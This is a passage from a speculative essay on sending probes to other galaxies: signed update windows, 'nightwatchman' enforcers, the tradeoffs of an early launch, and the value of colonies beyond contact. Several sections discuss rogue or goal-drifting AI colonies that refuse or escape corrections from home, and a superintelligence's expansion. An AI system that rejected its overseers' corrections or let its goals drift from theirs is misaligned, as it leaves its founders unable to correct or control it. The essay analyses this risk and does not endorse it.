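Expansion eventually gives colonies some protection without any effort on their part. A bubble that starts at home after *u* of the budget is gone can travel only *R*_max − *u*, exactly as far as an update sent at the same moment. So once it is too late for home to send a colony help, any disaster that starts at home will also fail to reach it, as will harmful orders from anyone who has captured home's transmitter.

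Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted out of contact, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. But neighbouring galaxies will stay in contact for a long time, about 130 billion years for two unbound galaxies now 10 million light-years apart. Forethought also acknowledges that separation would not stop a colony from creating terrible suffering inside its own region.

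### Can updates make an early launch reversible?

Updates seem to let home launch early and still have time to reflect. Home could send probes at once, with instructions to wait for a signed message, and use the update window to decide what the message should say. At 0.99*c*, that window is about 61,000 years for NGC 300, 2.3 million years for Perseus–Pisces and 170 million years for the farthest galaxies.

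This works only if the colony hears and accepts the message, and if nobody captures or destroys home in the meantime. If several groups on Earth are bargaining over who gets what, each also needs to know that the others' probes will obey the eventual agreement, which may be hard to verify from outside. Sharing ownership of every probe, or putting a trusted representative of each group on board, might help.

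If this is not possible, the builders could send copies of the people who would have deliberated. Each probe might carry copies of a few leaders, or of everyone whose opinion its owners value, to continue the discussion during the flight or after landing. The copies might also try to work out what agreement Earth would have reached and carry it out. At 100 terabytes per mind, eight billion minds would need about 6.4 × 10²⁴ bits, or roughly 6 kilograms of DNA. This avoids the communication limit entirely, but copies on different probes could reach different conclusions, and nobody could reconcile those on the most distant probes afterwards.

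Launching early gains so little that it justifies only a tiny risk. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, launching 1,000 years sooner saves a millionth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the memory contains a ruinous mistake which 1,000 years of thought would reveal, and that a colony loses all its value if it misses or rejects the correction. Launching early and correcting later is then better than waiting only if fewer than one colony in 200,000 does so. Few engineers would guarantee such a low failure rate for a receiver, let alone for the goals of an intelligent machine.

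The answer changes if home is in danger. With a one in 100,000 chance of destruction each year, a 1,000-year wait carries a 1% risk that nothing ever launches. If home is destroyed after an early launch, no correction will arrive, but on these numbers there is still an 80% chance that the colonies don't need one. Launching early is now better as long as fewer than about 4% of colonies miss the correction, which is a demanding but not absurd standard.

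A civilisation that fears for its own survival could also begin with nearby stars. Colonies there would protect it against local disasters, and home would always be able to send them updates. Home could watch these colonies for a while before launching to other galaxies. This would not satisfy those who fear disasters that spread across a whole galaxy, but it would limit the number of places where such a disaster could start.

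Forethought considers it imprudent to send probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them. The risk of being outrun applies to a nightwatchman sent as cargo. One sent as data travels at light speed and can arrive before the probe lands. But a rogue colony would refuse to run it unless the builders had put a simpler enforcer on board, powerful enough to install it. Whether an early launch can be reversed therefore depends on how reliable that first enforcer is, and the senders cannot improve it once the probe has left.

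### Are colonies beyond contact worth founding?

If most colonies in a fast expansion can never signal home, the launchers need a reason to found them other than what they might get back. Olson illustrates the problem with Bostrom's argument about a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It would still have reasons to settle other galaxies, because it could use their resources to run more calculations or build stronger defences around the planet. But a colony that can't send even a message can't send resources or results either. It has no value to such an AI, and launching it takes resources, so Olson expects this AI to stop at *R*₁, the farthest distance from which a colony can signal home. That would leave up to seven-eighths of the volume within its reach unsettled.

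The practical limit is probably closer than *R*₁, because a signal from a colony at *R*₁ would arrive only at the end of time. One rough estimate, which assumes the goal is to receive large amounts of energy at home by laser, puts the useful limit at about 5 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius contains less than 3% of the affectable universe.

Other launchers might value distant colonies for their own sake. Olson compares the colonies to remote descendants. People may have children partly for support in old age, but nobody expects support from a great-great-grandchild, and many still want their distant descendants to live well. He suggests the settlements nobody at home will ever see may be the most important part of humanity's legacy.

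The comparison is persuasive only if the colonies' lives are likely to be good. People who leave something to their descendants have some idea of what human lives are like, but a colony beyond *R*₁ may have billions of years to become something its founders would have hated. Someone who thinks terrible outcomes are as likely and as large as good ones has no reason to found such a colony, but someone who thinks they are rare has a strong reason, because these colonies could be most of what a fast expansion achieves. Home can improve the odds through memory and updates sent before the deadline, but it will never learn whether either worked.

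The founders also can't count on the expansion stopping where they want. Olson points out that it can continue without a shared goal, as long as each colony sees some advantage in settling the nearest empty galaxies, even if the advantage differs each time. An AI that cared only about its home planet would have to keep its colonies' goals aligned with its own for billions of years to make them stop at *R*₁. If their goals drifted, many would probably carry on past *R*₁, and any colonies they founded there could never be observed from home.
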